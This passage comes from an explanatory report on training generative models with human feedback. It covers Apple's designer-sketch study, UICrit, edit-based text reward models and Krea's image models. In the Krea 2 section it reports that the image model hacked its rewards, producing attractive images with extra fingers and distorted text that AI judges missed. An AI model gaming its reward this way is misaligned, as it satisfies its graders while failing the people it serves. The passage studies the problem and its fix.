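loss = max(0, rejected score − chosen score + 0.01)

If the chosen page leads by 0.004, the loss is 0.006, and training widens the gap. Once the lead reaches 0.01, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. The Bradley–Terry loss never quite reaches zero, so training with it always favors a slightly wider gap.

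The researchers added about half the pairs in this training themselves, using UIClip's own scores to pick the winners. They drew these pairs from the full range of pages because the designers had seen only the best 8 of every 32.

The researchers had the generator, the model that writes the pages, produce 32 pages for each of about 11,600 descriptions. The reward model scored them all. For each description, the highest-scoring page became the chosen one and a randomly selected page became the rejected one. The researchers then trained the generator on these pairs with ORPO, a method related to DPO. Both methods make the chosen page more likely relative to the rejected one, but ORPO adds a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen page, whereas DPO compares the model with its starting version.

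The generator therefore learned from designers' pairs only indirectly, through a reward model that was trained on 181 sketches and then labelled roughly 11,600 new pairs, about 64 per sketch. A good sketch can influence many training pairs this way, but so can a mistake by the reward model.

### Quantity against quality

Six members of the research team, all experts in human-computer interaction, checked the quality of the designers' pairs. They chose the better page in each pair without knowing which page was labelled as better or what kind of feedback the pair came from. They made 695 judgements in total.

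All four interfaces had the same amount of designer time, about 220 minutes each. The last column gives a rough measure of usable signal, calculated by multiplying the number of pairs by the difference between the rates of agreement and disagreement.

| Feedback | Pairs | Time per pair | Experts agreed | Surplus of agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% | −17 |
| Commenting | 152 | 87 seconds | 57.3% | 22 |
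| Sketching | 181 | 73 seconds | 63.6% | 49 |
| Revising | 64 | 207 seconds | 76.1% | 33 |

Designers produced 4.8 rankings a minute but needed 3.45 minutes for each revision, so one revision took as long as 16 or 17 rankings. Experts agreed with those rankings about as often as they would by chance, so if their agreement is a fair guide, the rankings had almost no value. Sketches have the largest surplus because designers made almost three times as many sketches as revisions, which outweighed the sketches' lower quality.

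However, the surplus for rankings is very uncertain. If the experts divided their judgements evenly among the four kinds of feedback, each agreement rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With 1,063 pairs, rankings would have the same surplus as sketches at an agreement rate of just 52.3%. A large set of votes could be valuable even if it agrees with experts only slightly more often than chance, and this check was too small to rule that out.

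The agreement rates also measure somewhat different things. To agree on a ranking, the expert had to prefer the same one of two separate designs as the designer did, which designers often disagree about, while agreeing with a revision only required noticing that a professional had improved a page. The filtering also made ranking harder because it removed the weakest pages and left pairs of similar quality.

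Designers' votes can be informative when the designs differ more. In *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), professional designers compared work by eleven AI models, some much stronger than others. AI judges with a written rubric of 22 criteria agreed with the designers' choices in 76.6% of comparisons, so those choices were far from random. An application builder that wants votes on style may therefore learn more from pairs that visibly differ than from two similar pages by the same model.

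### The blind comparisons

Wu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-Coder on each of the four kinds of feedback. They compared these versions with the original model and with one trained using UIClip alone. Six experts from the research team looked at screenshots of pages that two models had made from the same description and picked the better design, without knowing which model had made which. They made 405 comparisons, about 27 for each pair of models.

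The model trained on sketches and the one trained on revisions both beat the original. The sketch model had the highest rating, but its lead over the revision model was not statistically significant. Training on comments or rankings made no clear difference, and the ranking model came last. Sketches also had the largest surplus of agreements, and rankings had the smallest.

The training set-up may have put rankings at a disadvantage. Every reward model was trained for 100 steps on batches of 32. If each batch contained 32 pairs, half of them from designers, training used each ranking only about 1.5 times, but each sketch about 9 times and each revision 25 times. The comparison shows what 220 minutes of each kind of feedback achieved under one fixed recipe, and a different recipe might have got more out of the 1,063 rankings.

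In a second round, the researchers tested whether the sketches would help other models. They used the same reward model to train the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and the newer Qwen3-Coder, which has 30 billion parameters. Both models' improvements were statistically significant.

Qwen3-Coder, however, was already significantly better than the sketch-trained Qwen2.5-Coder before it had any designer feedback. An application builder might therefore gain more by switching to a newer model than by collecting feedback on the old one. But the two gains add up, and the designers didn't have to start again, because their sketches of the older model's faults also helped to train its successor. This suggests that human judgements can stay useful after the model they describe has been replaced. Each generator was trained on new pairs, built from pages it had written itself and the reward model had scored.

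### How much the GPT-5 result means

The Qwen3-Coder model trained on 181 sketches also beat OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Wu and colleagues conclude that a small amount of expert feedback can let a smaller model outperform a much larger commercial one. The result is impressive for so few sketches, but there are several reasons to treat it cautiously.

The comparison used GPT-5 at its default "medium" reasoning effort and limited every model to 4,096 tokens of output, which the researchers considered enough to code the part of the page visible on the first screen. But a reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and output limits often include that text. If this one did, GPT-5 may have had too few tokens left for the page. The Qwen models in the test didn't have this problem.

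The task also suited the tuned models, because the researchers had trained them on a fixed prompt that asked for a page resembling an award-winning iPhone app, with no JavaScript. They then tested every model on screenshots of web pages. GPT-5 had no comparable training. A company whose product always uses the same prompt could benefit from this advantage too, but the advantage isn't evidence that the tuned model was better at design in general.

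It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the designers' feedback. In the first round, training with UIClip alone had improved Qwen2.5-Coder. The second round had no UIClip-only version of Qwen3-Coder for comparison, so some of that model's improvement may have come from UIClip and the extra training.

The few judges were all members of the research team, so they had a stake in the result. They didn't know which model had made which page, but they may have shared a taste in design. The researchers also tested for statistical significance only in the direction the ratings already pointed, which halves the p-values and makes borderline differences look more certain. All the models they trained came from the Qwen family, so they acknowledge that the results may overstate how well the method generalises.

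The comparison reflects the state of the field in 2025. When Huang and colleagues tested newer models in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 won 78% of its comparisons and GPT-6 Astra won 68%. Their test left out both GPT-5 and Apple's tuned model, and the models had to produce editable design files averaging nine screens. The results therefore can't show where the tuned model would rank today, but they do show how much competing models have improved.

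### From screenshots to working websites

Screenshots can't show whether a button works or how long a customer needs to find the bread she wants to order. Wu and colleagues say that assessing this would require a judge that can use a running app. *FlowEval*, a later project by Apple researchers (Wu, Vaithilingam and colleagues), compares the steps people take through a real website with the steps through a generated copy. In a small study, FlowEval's measures correlated strongly with expert judgements.

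The Apple study's first author also worked on a follow-up that trains models on how people use a site. In Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, 24 people each tried to complete one task on each of 15 generated websites while a browser extension recorded the screen. They then watched their recordings and wrote down any problems. The researchers compared four sources of criticism:

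- the users' written comments
- an AI model's analysis of the screen recordings
- comments from an AI agent that had used the sites itself
- comments from an AI agent that had only read the code

A coding agent revised each site according to the criticism. The researchers then traced every changed line back to the step in which the original model had written it, and corrected that step. This gave them a record of how the model could have built the better site from the start, which they used as an example for it to imitate.

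They trained two open-weight models this way and had each build 14 new websites. An AI agent then attempted 184 tasks on them.

| Source of criticism | Tasks completed, Inkling Small | Tasks completed, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| Recordings of users | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| AI agent using the site | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Users' written comments | 75.5% | 86.4% |
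| AI agent reading the code | 71.7% | 83.2% |

Recordings produced the best results for both models. They also produced the highest ratings when six people compared the sites, although the margins of error overlapped. The users' own comments did less well, as designers' comments had in the Apple study, possibly because people don't mention everything that slows them down. But the recordings yielded more criticisms (585, compared with 341 written comments), so quantity may explain part of the difference.

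Feedback that helps repair an existing site doesn't necessarily help train a model to make new ones. Code inspection produced by far the most criticisms, 2,979, and the sites the coding agent repaired with them ranked first or tied for first in task completion. But the models trained on these repairs completed fewer tasks than the original models.

Recordings appeal to the website company because the baker produces them just by using the product. But they can contain her customers' names and orders, so collecting them would raise the same consent and confidentiality problems as sharing logs.

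### UICrit: criticism without a better version

Researchers had collected designers' comments before the Apple study. For *UICrit* (2024), Duan, Chen and colleagues hired seven designers to review 983 Android app screens. The designers wrote or approved 3,059 criticisms, marked the relevant part of the screen for each, and rated each screen's appearance, usability and overall quality. Each criticism had to explain what good design would look like, how the screen fell short and how to fix it.

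These criticisms closely resemble Apple's sketches but took much longer to make. The seven designers worked full-time for about two weeks, or roughly half an hour per screen, compared with 73 seconds for a sketch. They also had to fill in a rating form and check comments from Google's Gemini model, accepting only 13% as valid.

Duan and colleagues used the data to improve an AI critic rather than a model that writes pages. They put up to eight reviewed screens into Gemini's prompt as examples, choosing screens that resembled the new one in appearance and purpose. This improved its criticism by 55% over a prompt without examples. The method didn't change Gemini's weights, so an application builder could use it without the provider's help. However, the three people who scored Gemini's comments during development agreed only moderately better than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3).

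UICrit's researchers suggested that their data could also train a reward model for generated interfaces. Each screen has a rating that could serve as a target, but no improved version to pair it with. Apple's researchers created improved versions for their own data by having a model apply the criticisms, and the same step might work on UICrit. *Visual Prompting with Iterative Refinement for Design Critique Generation* (2024) describes a later, larger version of UICrit with 11,344 criticisms of 1,000 screens, each reviewed by three designers.

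UICrit also found almost no correlation (0.02) between the designers' overall ratings and the apps' ratings in Google's app store. This is only weak evidence that designers don't represent users, because most apps contributed only one or a few screens and store ratings also reflect prices, advertisements and slow loading. But a company that trains on expert taste still needs to check whether its customers are happier.

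### Do edits beat votes in prose?

The closest test on written text is CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025). Annotators picked the better of two long answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. They also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked boxes to explain why. As with Apple's sketches, the model then fixed the problems people had marked. It rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite produced a new pair, the text before and after the change.

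The researchers trained one version of the model on the annotators' votes and others on different sets of corrections. Human judges made 263 comparisons of the results:

- The original model had a rating of 1383.
- Training on votes raised it to 1465.
- Training on pairs of original answers and complete rewrites raised it to 1612.
- Training on every individual correction raised it to 1634.

On the usual rating scale, the 169-point lead of individual corrections over votes means winning about 73% of comparisons. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, so the true advantage could be tiny. The models also had different starting points, because those trained on corrections had first learned to imitate the rewritten answers and the one trained on votes had not. That step alone left the model's rating almost unchanged, at 1377, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

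Votes seemed to help here, unlike in Apple's study, and the annotators agreed with one another moderately well. Detailed feedback also added proportionally less time than it did in Apple's study. Annotators took 455 seconds to highlight and vote on each pair of answers, only 9% longer than to vote alone, because they spent most of the time reading. An Apple designer could choose between two pages in 12 seconds, and a sketch took six times as long. The case for detailed feedback is therefore strongest where a person has to study the output carefully anyway.

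In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 AI-generated paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction. The writers made 8,035 edits, nearly 8 per paragraph, to remove faults such as clichés and unnecessary explanations. The researchers argue that choosing between two bad paragraphs does little to improve a model, whereas an edit shows what a better paragraph looks like. In their tests, professional writers generally preferred paragraphs edited by other writers to those edited by an AI, and preferred both to the unedited originals.

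Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, 2025) then trained reward models on an enlarged set of these edits, along with the scores from 1 to 10 that each paragraph received before and after editing. They tested the models on 4,729 pairs of texts from five sources. Experts had judged the pairs from four sources, and ordinary visitors to Arena had judged those from the fifth. The table compares their best model with Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, by how often each picked the text that the human judges preferred.

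| Test set | Judges | Trained on edits | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Experts | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| Art or Artifice | Experts | 80.6% | 68.1% |
| LAMP-test | Experts | 72.6% | 54.2% |
| Style Mimic | Experts | 67.3% | 34.0% |
| LM Arena | Public | 51.0% | 55.8% |
| Average | | 74.3% | 60.5% |

The model trained on edits was much better at predicting expert judgements, but it predicted Arena's votes no better than chance. This may be partly because the public's votes are noisier, since no model in the test exceeded 60% on them. Professional writers and Arena's visitors may also prefer different writing. A provider that trained on these edits could produce prose that editors admire without winning more public votes.

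The average slightly overstates how well the edit-trained model judges quality, because one of the sets, Synthetic Mirror, compares human writing with AI writing. A commercial AI detector scored 100% on it without any training in judging quality. Without that set, the averages would be 67.9% and 53.0%, still a large difference.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the edits. A version trained only on pairs of original and edited paragraphs averaged 67.7%, while one trained only on the numerical scores averaged 73.4%, almost as much as the best model, which used both. The writers' scores may therefore have been at least as useful as the pairs. The researchers didn't collect votes from the same writers on the same paragraphs, so the study doesn't directly compare edits with votes.

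They did check whether the reward model was useful in practice. For each of 100 AI-written drafts, another model produced 20 edited versions, and the reward model picked the best. Nine professional writers then ranked that version against a random edit and the original draft. The reward model's choice had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft, so most of the improvement came from choosing well among the edits.

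### Edits in ordinary products

Apple's designers each received a meal voucher for an hour of their time, and Chakrabarty and colleagues' nine writers earned $100 for ranking ten sets of texts. A baker correcting her own headline does it for free and has a good reason to do it properly. Misra and colleagues see this as the main appeal of edits from products in daily use. But she may be adding a fact the model couldn't have known, such as a new opening time, whereas a professional editor is more likely to be correcting the style.

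An application builder also can't know in advance whether to imitate users' edits, treat them as preferences or try to minimise the amount of editing. Misra and colleagues suggest training a separate model by each method and trying them all in the product. The software tracks how much users edit each model's output and gradually shifts towards the model that needs the least editing, while still trying less-tested ones. This combination did best with their simulated users.

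Training on small edits also carries a technical risk. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO could make their model break down completely when the two texts in a pair differed by only one correction. They got better results from a variant designed for similar pairs. Providers' preference-tuning services generally use DPO, so a website company that uploads thousands of lightly edited headlines should test the tuned model carefully before giving it to bakers.

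## Krea and Black Forest Labs: training an image model on one chosen taste

Krea runs an application for making and editing images with AI models from many companies, including Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image models. The two companies released FLUX.1 Krea on July 31, 2025, as The Decoder reported in *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*. Black Forest Labs supplied an unfinished model, and Krea chose a style and trained the model towards it. Krea has since trained its own models, Krea 2 and Krea 3, so like Cursor it now provides models as well as building applications.

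Apple's study compared ways of expressing a judgement, but developers also have to decide how many people's judgements should go into a model. Perez and Rodriguez write in *A New Krea* that their company listens to its community first, then builds products, and only then has "earned" the right to do research. Krea had more than 20 million users when they wrote this, but it trained its image models on the preferences of a small group it picked itself, and gave its users the resulting models.

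### The "AI look"

Krea wanted to get rid of the waxy skin, blurred backgrounds, and bland compositions that it calls the "AI look." The ordinary version of FLUX.1 had some of these faults. According to fal, a company that hosts both versions, the ordinary one tended to give people shiny faces and dimpled chins, and to make them look alike.

Krea blamed the way developers measure progress. Most benchmarks test whether an image matches the request, for example whether a horse is riding an astronaut or a wine glass is full to the brim. A dull picture can score well on these tests as long as it is correct.

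Developers use aesthetic scorers, models that predict how attractive people will find an image, to select training images and evaluate results. Krea's post on FLUX.1 Krea, quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), reports that one popular scorer, LAION Aesthetics, is strongly biased towards pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images.

Suppose a developer has a million photographs, 20% of them with blurred backgrounds, and the scorer passes 30% of the blurred ones but only 10% of the sharp ones. The developer keeps 60,000 blurred and 80,000 sharp photographs, so the blurred share rises to 43%. If a second scorer with the same pass rates then filters these, 18,000 blurred and 8,000 sharp ones remain, and the share rises to 69%. A model trained on them will blur the background unless someone asks it not to.

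Many scorers also work from images with very little detail. *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model*, a summary of Krea's post, says that several are versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and works on images of 224 by 224 pixels. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 21 times as many pixels, and once it is shrunk to that size, skin with pores probably looks much the same as waxy skin. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), another set of notes on the post, adds that these scorers have trouble ranking images from today's stronger models.

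A scorer that favours bright portraits may well reflect the taste of the people whose ratings it learned from. But many developers use the same few scorers, which pushes their models towards the same default style. Krea still considers scorers useful for throwing out bad images.

### Why pooling helps with fingers but not with style

Krea's other explanation concerns preference data. Krea thinks large and varied data helps with anatomy, text, structure and following the request, because annotators mostly agree on what is correct. If they compare two pictures of a hand, for example, nearly all of them want five fingers, so their disagreements are mostly mistakes, which more votes help to cancel out. If each annotator picks the correct hand 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of eleven about 99%.

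Disagreements about style don't cancel out in this way. If 60% of people like one style and 40% another, a thousand more votes only measure the split more precisely. Krea calls mixing tastes "almost adversarial" and gives the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A model could easily learn either preference alone, but Krea argues that the combined data is "not biased enough to make either party happy". The mathematics of aggregation makes this intuition more exact by showing when pooled votes favour a bland option that few people would choose for themselves.

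The two tastes in this example conflict only when a request leaves the style open. A model can learn to produce both fashion photography and line drawings, so a user who wants a minimalist drawing can ask for one. But if the baker types "a woman holding a loaf", the model has to choose the light, the colours and the medium for her. Krea's argument is therefore mainly about defaults, which matter a great deal because most people never write long instructions about style.

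### How Krea trained FLUX.1 Krea

An application builder that wants to change a model's taste usually has to start from a finished model, as with Google's preference tuning. Krea thought most open-weight image models had already had too much of this tuning to be easily reshaped.

Black Forest Labs gave Krea an earlier version instead, called flux-dev-raw. Its pictures looked much worse than those of the best finished models, but it could produce coherent scenes and a wide range of objects, people, camera angles and media. It also had no AI look to remove. The finished FLUX.1 Krea has 12 billion parameters, according to Black Forest Labs.

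Krea then trained the model in two stages. First, the model learned to imitate pictures Krea had hand-picked to match its own standards, along with some good images from Krea 1, the company's earlier model. Second, Krea collected preference pairs internally and used them in several rounds of a method it calls TPO, a variant of preference optimisation. The annotators knew the model's weaknesses well, and Krea made sure they saw varied images.

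Krea also tried public preference datasets but found that they led to unexpected behaviour. It concluded that fewer than a million examples are enough for good post-training, and that their quality matters more than their number. It recommends deliberately overfitting to a particular style, which it found often works better and is easier to manage.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model "opinionated" and presents it as the open-weights version of Krea 1. Anyone could download the weights under a non-commercial licence, and Black Forest Labs sold commercial licences, so the provider gained a new product based on its customer's taste. For safety, Black Forest Labs filtered unlawful material from the data, and both companies then fine-tuned the model to make abuse harder.

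This is a closer relationship than the usual feedback channels allow. Krea didn't have to send complaints about waxy skin for Black Forest Labs to interpret, then hope for a better model. But Krea's taste went into a separate model, so the arrangement isn't evidence that it changed the general FLUX models.

### Early evidence on FLUX.1 Krea

Black Forest Labs said that people preferred FLUX.1 Krea to earlier open models and liked it about as much as FLUX1.1 [pro], one of its own closed models. The company didn't give win rates or identify the judges in its announcement. A comparison of this kind also pools the tastes of all its judges. If Krea is right that pooled preferences are a poor guide to style in training, they are also a questionable way to test a model's style.

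*the rise of opinionated models* describes a small outside test. The writer had an AI model describe three photographs in a paragraph each, then gave the descriptions to FLUX.1 Krea and OpenAI's image generator. With very short prompts, the two models had drawn different subjects, which made their styles hard to compare. OpenAI's picture of a cat on a cabinet was "unquestionably more correct", but the writer preferred Krea's. OpenAI's version of a portrait had shiny skin and a heavily blurred background, unlike Krea's.

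That description had asked for a shallow depth of field and "a soft bokeh effect" (a blurred background), so OpenAI's model was at least partly following the description. The test also had only one judge, who knew which picture was which and had already read Krea's account. It supports the claim that FLUX.1 Krea looks different, but provides little evidence of how many people would like it better.

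These comparisons also can't show what caused the difference, because FLUX.1 Krea combined a raw starting point, hand-picked images, synthetic images from Krea 1 and preference pairs from one group of annotators. To test the claim about taste, Krea could have trained one copy of flux-dev-raw on pairs labelled by its own annotators and another on the same number of pairs labelled by a broad mix of people. People who love fashion photography and people who love minimalist drawing could then have judged images from both models.

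### Krea 2: hand-picked images

Krea moved away from a single look in its next model. In *Krea 2 Technical Report* (June 2026), Lee, Millon and colleagues present Krea 2 as a tool for exploring many styles, and criticise other image models for converging on a narrow set of defaults. Krea still chose the model's direction, but it now wanted a range of styles as well as beauty.

When collecting training images, Krea used quality scores only to remove extremely poor pictures, because a standard filter may reject a photograph blurred on purpose. It also excluded AI-generated images from pretraining, the first and longest stage. Lee and colleagues found that even a small proportion of these images biased the model, apparently because synthetic pictures are easier to learn from than real ones.

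After pretraining and an intermediate stage on selected sources, Krea fine-tuned the model on a small, hand-picked set of beautiful images. This made its pictures more attractive and corrected excessive colour saturation and odd textures. The researchers trained a separate version for each visual domain, then merged them into one general model by combining their weights. Merging helped less later in training because the versions' improvements began to conflict. This fits Krea's view that good styles can't simply be added together, but Lee and colleagues don't say which domains conflicted or by how much.

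### Preference pairs and a fault in DPO

Krea next trained the model on preference pairs in two steps. It first generated a large number of synthetic pairs, using a method similar to "delta learning", which relies more on the contrast between two examples than on the quality of either. Most pairs contained at least one on-policy image. Krea then refined the model using only human judgements, all collected in-house from people who knew the model's strengths and quirks.

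Using synthetic pairs first makes sense because they cost little and can correct obvious faults in bulk, which leaves the scarce human judgements for finer distinctions. But synthetic pairs can also pass on the preferences of whatever produced them, so the human step has to undo any resulting bias. Lee and colleagues don't publish the number of pairs in either step.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) caused a problem here, because its loss depends only on how much the preferred image's likelihood grows relative to the rejected one's. Suppose two portraits both start with a relative likelihood of 100. Training could raise the preferred one to 200 and lower the other to 40, or it could lower both, to 50 and 10. The ratio is 5 to 1 in each case, so the DPO loss is the same, but in the second case the model has become less likely to produce the portrait the annotator preferred.

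Krea's model regularly took the second route across different mixtures of preference data. This is fine if both portraits are worse than the model's usual output, because the model should then avoid both. But if the preferred portrait is good, the model is moving away from good pictures and towards images that nobody has judged. Late in training, this drift showed up as artefacts in the images' fine detail.

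Krea's remedy is STPO, a variant of DPO that modifies the formula and adds a second loss to limit the drift. An imitation term like the one in ORPO, the method in Apple's study, would work here. Lee and colleagues don't give the equations or compare STPO with ordinary DPO, so other developers can learn about the problem from Krea's account more easily than they can copy the solution.

### Four rewards and an extra finger

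Krea 2's last main stage is reinforcement learning with a method similar to GRPO. The model produces a group of images for each request, reward models score them, and training makes the images that score above the group's average more likely. Krea combines four rewards:

- an aesthetic reward, trained on pairwise preferences
- a reward for following the request
- a reward for rendering text correctly
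- a reward for sound structure, without artefacts

The aesthetic reward guides training in this stage. For this reward, Krea considered the two designs Meta had used for its character chatbots: a Bradley–Terry model that scores one output at a time and a judge that compares two outputs. Krea's judge was a vision-language model, which takes text and images as input.

The pairwise judge can make better use of a large model's ability to reason, but it may favour an image because of its position. It also needs more assessments. For a group of 16 images, the Bradley–Terry model makes 16, while a judge that compares every pair makes 120, or 240 if it sees each pair in both orders to cancel out the effect of position. Krea chose the Bradley–Terry model because it offered the best balance of quality and efficiency for scoring images on this scale. Meta had made the same choice for reinforcement learning.

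Krea had argued a year earlier that a single number can't capture human taste, but its main reward is now a single number. This is less of a contradiction if the annotators share an artistic direction, because one score may then summarise their taste reasonably well. That score would still favour whichever style they liked most on average.

The reward for following the request is more objective. A judge breaks each request into separate requirements and checks them one at a time. For "a baker in a blue apron holding a loaf", it would check for the baker, the apron, its colour and the loaf. These checks give more information than one overall score, and an attractive image gets no credit for things it leaves out.

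Training only for beauty and following the request led to reward hacking. The model produced images that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. People see these faults immediately, but general-purpose AI judges often miss them. For example, a beautifully lit picture of a baker with six fingers might score 0.9 for beauty and 1.0 for following the request, while a duller picture with correct hands might score 0.7 and 1.0. Training would then favour the six-fingered picture, because its total is 1.9 rather than 1.7.

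Krea therefore trained a separate reward model to detect structural errors. If this model subtracted 0.5 for the extra finger, the first picture's total would fall to 1.4 and the correct picture would score higher. Krea had complained that the field pursued technical correctness at the expense of style, but when it trained for style, it still needed a reward for correctness to avoid malformed hands.

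### Downvotes that choose the practice questions

Training captions describe images in great detail, while users often type only a few words. Krea therefore built a prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request into a long description for the image model. "A woman holding a loaf" might become a paragraph about flour on her sleeves and grey morning light. Much of Krea 2's default taste probably comes from this step, because the expander fills in the details the user left out.

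Krea first trained the expander to turn short, vague requests into long captions. Another language model created the training pairs by rewriting long captions as requests a user might have typed. Krea then trained the expander with reinforcement learning, in which it expanded a request, the image model generated an image from the expansion, and reward models scored the image. Other checks tested whether the expansion was still faithful to the user's request.

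Real use of the product entered the training at this point, through practice requests that included actual prompts and earlier failures. Some of the failures came from bug reports and "internal downvotes". Lee and colleagues don't explain that phrase, but it suggests votes by Krea's staff more than by its customers. The team sorted the failures into types and kept every type represented. It also wrote requests to trigger known faults and generated many variants of those requests.

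From these, Krea selected requests that were "hard but not hopeless", because a request is useful for training when some of its expansions succeed and others fail. If they all score equally well or equally badly, the scores don't show which ones to encourage.

Krea's system uses votes differently from OpenAI's GPT-4o update, in which users' votes formed part of the reward. At Krea, a downvote only determines which request the expander trains on, and separate reward models score its answers, so the expander isn't rewarded for flattering the voter. However, the downvote carries little information about the voter's taste. If someone rejects a picture for being too gloomy, the expander will train on that request again, but it will learn to make the picture more cheerful only if the reward models score cheerful pictures higher.

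### Why the diversity reward had to stay on

The expander could also earn high scores by giving every request the same safe style. Reinforcement learning gives it no incentive to keep a style that scores slightly lower than another, even if many users would prefer that style.

Suppose the expander starts out equally likely to choose soft golden light, an ink drawing or a flat poster, and their average rewards are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.74. If β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.1, 46% of the pictures end up with golden light, 28% as ink drawings and 25% as posters. If β is 0.01, 99% of the pictures have golden light, so a reward difference too small for most people to care about eliminates almost all the variety.

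Krea countered this by rewarding groups of images that differed more from one another. It measured the differences with DINOv3, a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers. Krea also tried gradually reducing this diversity reward during training, but the expander quickly collapsed towards similar pictures once the reward's weight became too small, so Krea kept the reward on throughout.

The collapse is understandable, because the other rewards keep favouring the top-scoring style throughout training. An expander that has learned to offer variety will unlearn it once training stops rewarding variety. This is perhaps the most useful finding in Krea's account for other developers, since it describes what happened when the team changed one thing. But Lee and colleagues don't publish the reward weights or any measurements of variety, so it is hard to say how strongly another product would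 need to reward diversity.

Visual difference is also only a rough measure of useful variety. Four pictures generated from a prompt for a bakery could differ because they explore four styles or because one of them shows a bicycle shop. The faithfulness checks help to rule out the bicycle shop, but they don't measure whether a baker would want the four styles.

### Krea 3 and the return to checkable goals

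gen-ai.news' *Krea launched Krea 3 for fast and precise image editing* (2026) dates the launch of Krea 3 to October 15, 2026. Krea advertises it mainly for its speed, its low price and its precision. A user draws a box around a jacket, asks for cherry red suede, and the model redraws the jacket while leaving the rest of the picture alone.

Much of this is easier to measure than beauty. A program can compare the pixels outside the box before and after the edit without relying on anyone's taste. Taste still matters inside the box, where the model has to produce red suede that looks good. Krea's technical report on the model covers both preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. But companies that edit thousands of product photographs probably care more about keeping the product intact than about the model's artistic direction.

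Krea has made Krea 3 its default image model and removed FLUX.1 Krea from its application, although users can still download the weights. When Krea 3 became the default, its API did not yet support style references, a Krea 2 feature that lets users show the model a picture whose style they want. The removal of FLUX.1 Krea suggests that a distinctive taste wasn't enough to keep a model in the product for long. It doesn't mean that the opinionated model failed, since companies often retire image models.

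### Is a chosen taste a better default?

The best independent evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks image generators by people's blind votes. Lee and colleagues report that Krea 2 ranked in the top ten for generating images from text and second among models from independent laboratories. On the page where it publishes the model's code, Krea claims first place among independent laboratories. The two claims may date from different days, and such rankings change quickly. For example, Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) reports that the company's latest model ranks 14 places above FLUX 3 Image, which had reached Krea's users two months earlier.

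Krea 2's place in the top ten is good evidence that many people like its pictures, but weak evidence for training on a chosen taste, because voters judge the whole picture, including its sharpness and how well it matches the request. The model's architecture, its billions of training images and its prompt expander all contribute to the picture. Lee and colleagues publish comparisons of several architectural choices, such as different text encoders, but none that isolates the effect of the in-house annotators' preferences.

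Pooled votes may also be unfair to a model with a distinctive style. If 40% of voters choose its pictures 90% of the time and the other 60% choose them 20% of the time, it wins 48% of comparisons and ranks just below a bland rival, even though the first group would be much happier with it. Detecting this would require separate results for photographers, illustrators and shop owners.

Krea's product range suggests that training a model more strongly toward one taste isn't always better. Cloudflare's product page *Krea 2 Large* says that the Large version had "softer post-training" than Medium, gives rawer and more flexible results, and at its best produces pictures that Medium can't match. Krea also publishes Krea 2 RAW, a pretrained version for customers who want to do their own fine-tuning. A professional who will adjust every picture may prefer a model with a weaker default style, while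 someone who types a short prompt and takes the first result depends on the taste of whoever trained the model.

Krea's taste may not suit that second person. A baker advertising a birthday cake may want a bright picture with a soft background, which is common in food photography and close to the look Krea set out to avoid. She could switch to another model in Krea's application, but if the website company had built FLUX.1 Krea into its product, she would probably never learn that there was a choice of model.

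*the rise of opinionated models* predicts that more developers will choose a style openly, and that film and animation studios will train private models in their own styles. The author also likes such models because they make it obvious that someone chose how the pictures look. The argument has some force, since a model trained on LAION's favourites also reflects a taste, which its developer may never have examined. When a developer states its choice, users can at least disagree with it.

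Krea's founders have promised models that learn each user's taste and improve with use. Krea 2's style references are a simpler step in that direction, because the user shows the model what she likes each time. Lee and colleagues hope to train one model from several specialist teachers, which they say avoids the conflicts that come from merging models. They report that the method works with their internal specialists but haven't yet published the results. If the results are confirmed, a provider may not have to choose between a single strong style and a bland average.

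Black Forest Labs now offers other companies something like the arrangement it had with Krea. Its *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) introduces a smaller open-weights model with a base version for fine-tuning. Businesses can also license the weights of its larger models and train them on their own visual style with help from its engineers. A website company that did this would still have to decide whether to train for the taste of its designers, the bakers who use its product, or the bakers' customers.

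## Whose taste counts: designers who disagree and the mathematics of aggregation

Training one model on many people's choices works best if those people mostly want the same thing. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) tested this on generated interfaces in *DesignPref*. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced four versions of a mobile screen for each of 100 descriptions, which gave 600 pairs of screens. Twenty people with design training picked a winner in every pair and said whether it was "better" or "much better", for a total of 12,000 judgements.

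A follow-up by the same researchers, *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), reports the same agreement figures as *DesignPref* to three decimal places. It evidently uses the same judgements, so it doesn't independently confirm the disagreement. *DesignPref* describes the participants as professional designers with at least a year's experience, but the follow-up describes them as ranging from students who had completed an introductory course to people whose jobs involved design.

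### How much the designers agreed

Any two participants picked the same screen 62.4% of the time on average. People who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance people reach:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it equals (0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.25. That is low, though the experts in Apple's study agreed even less with the designers' rankings.

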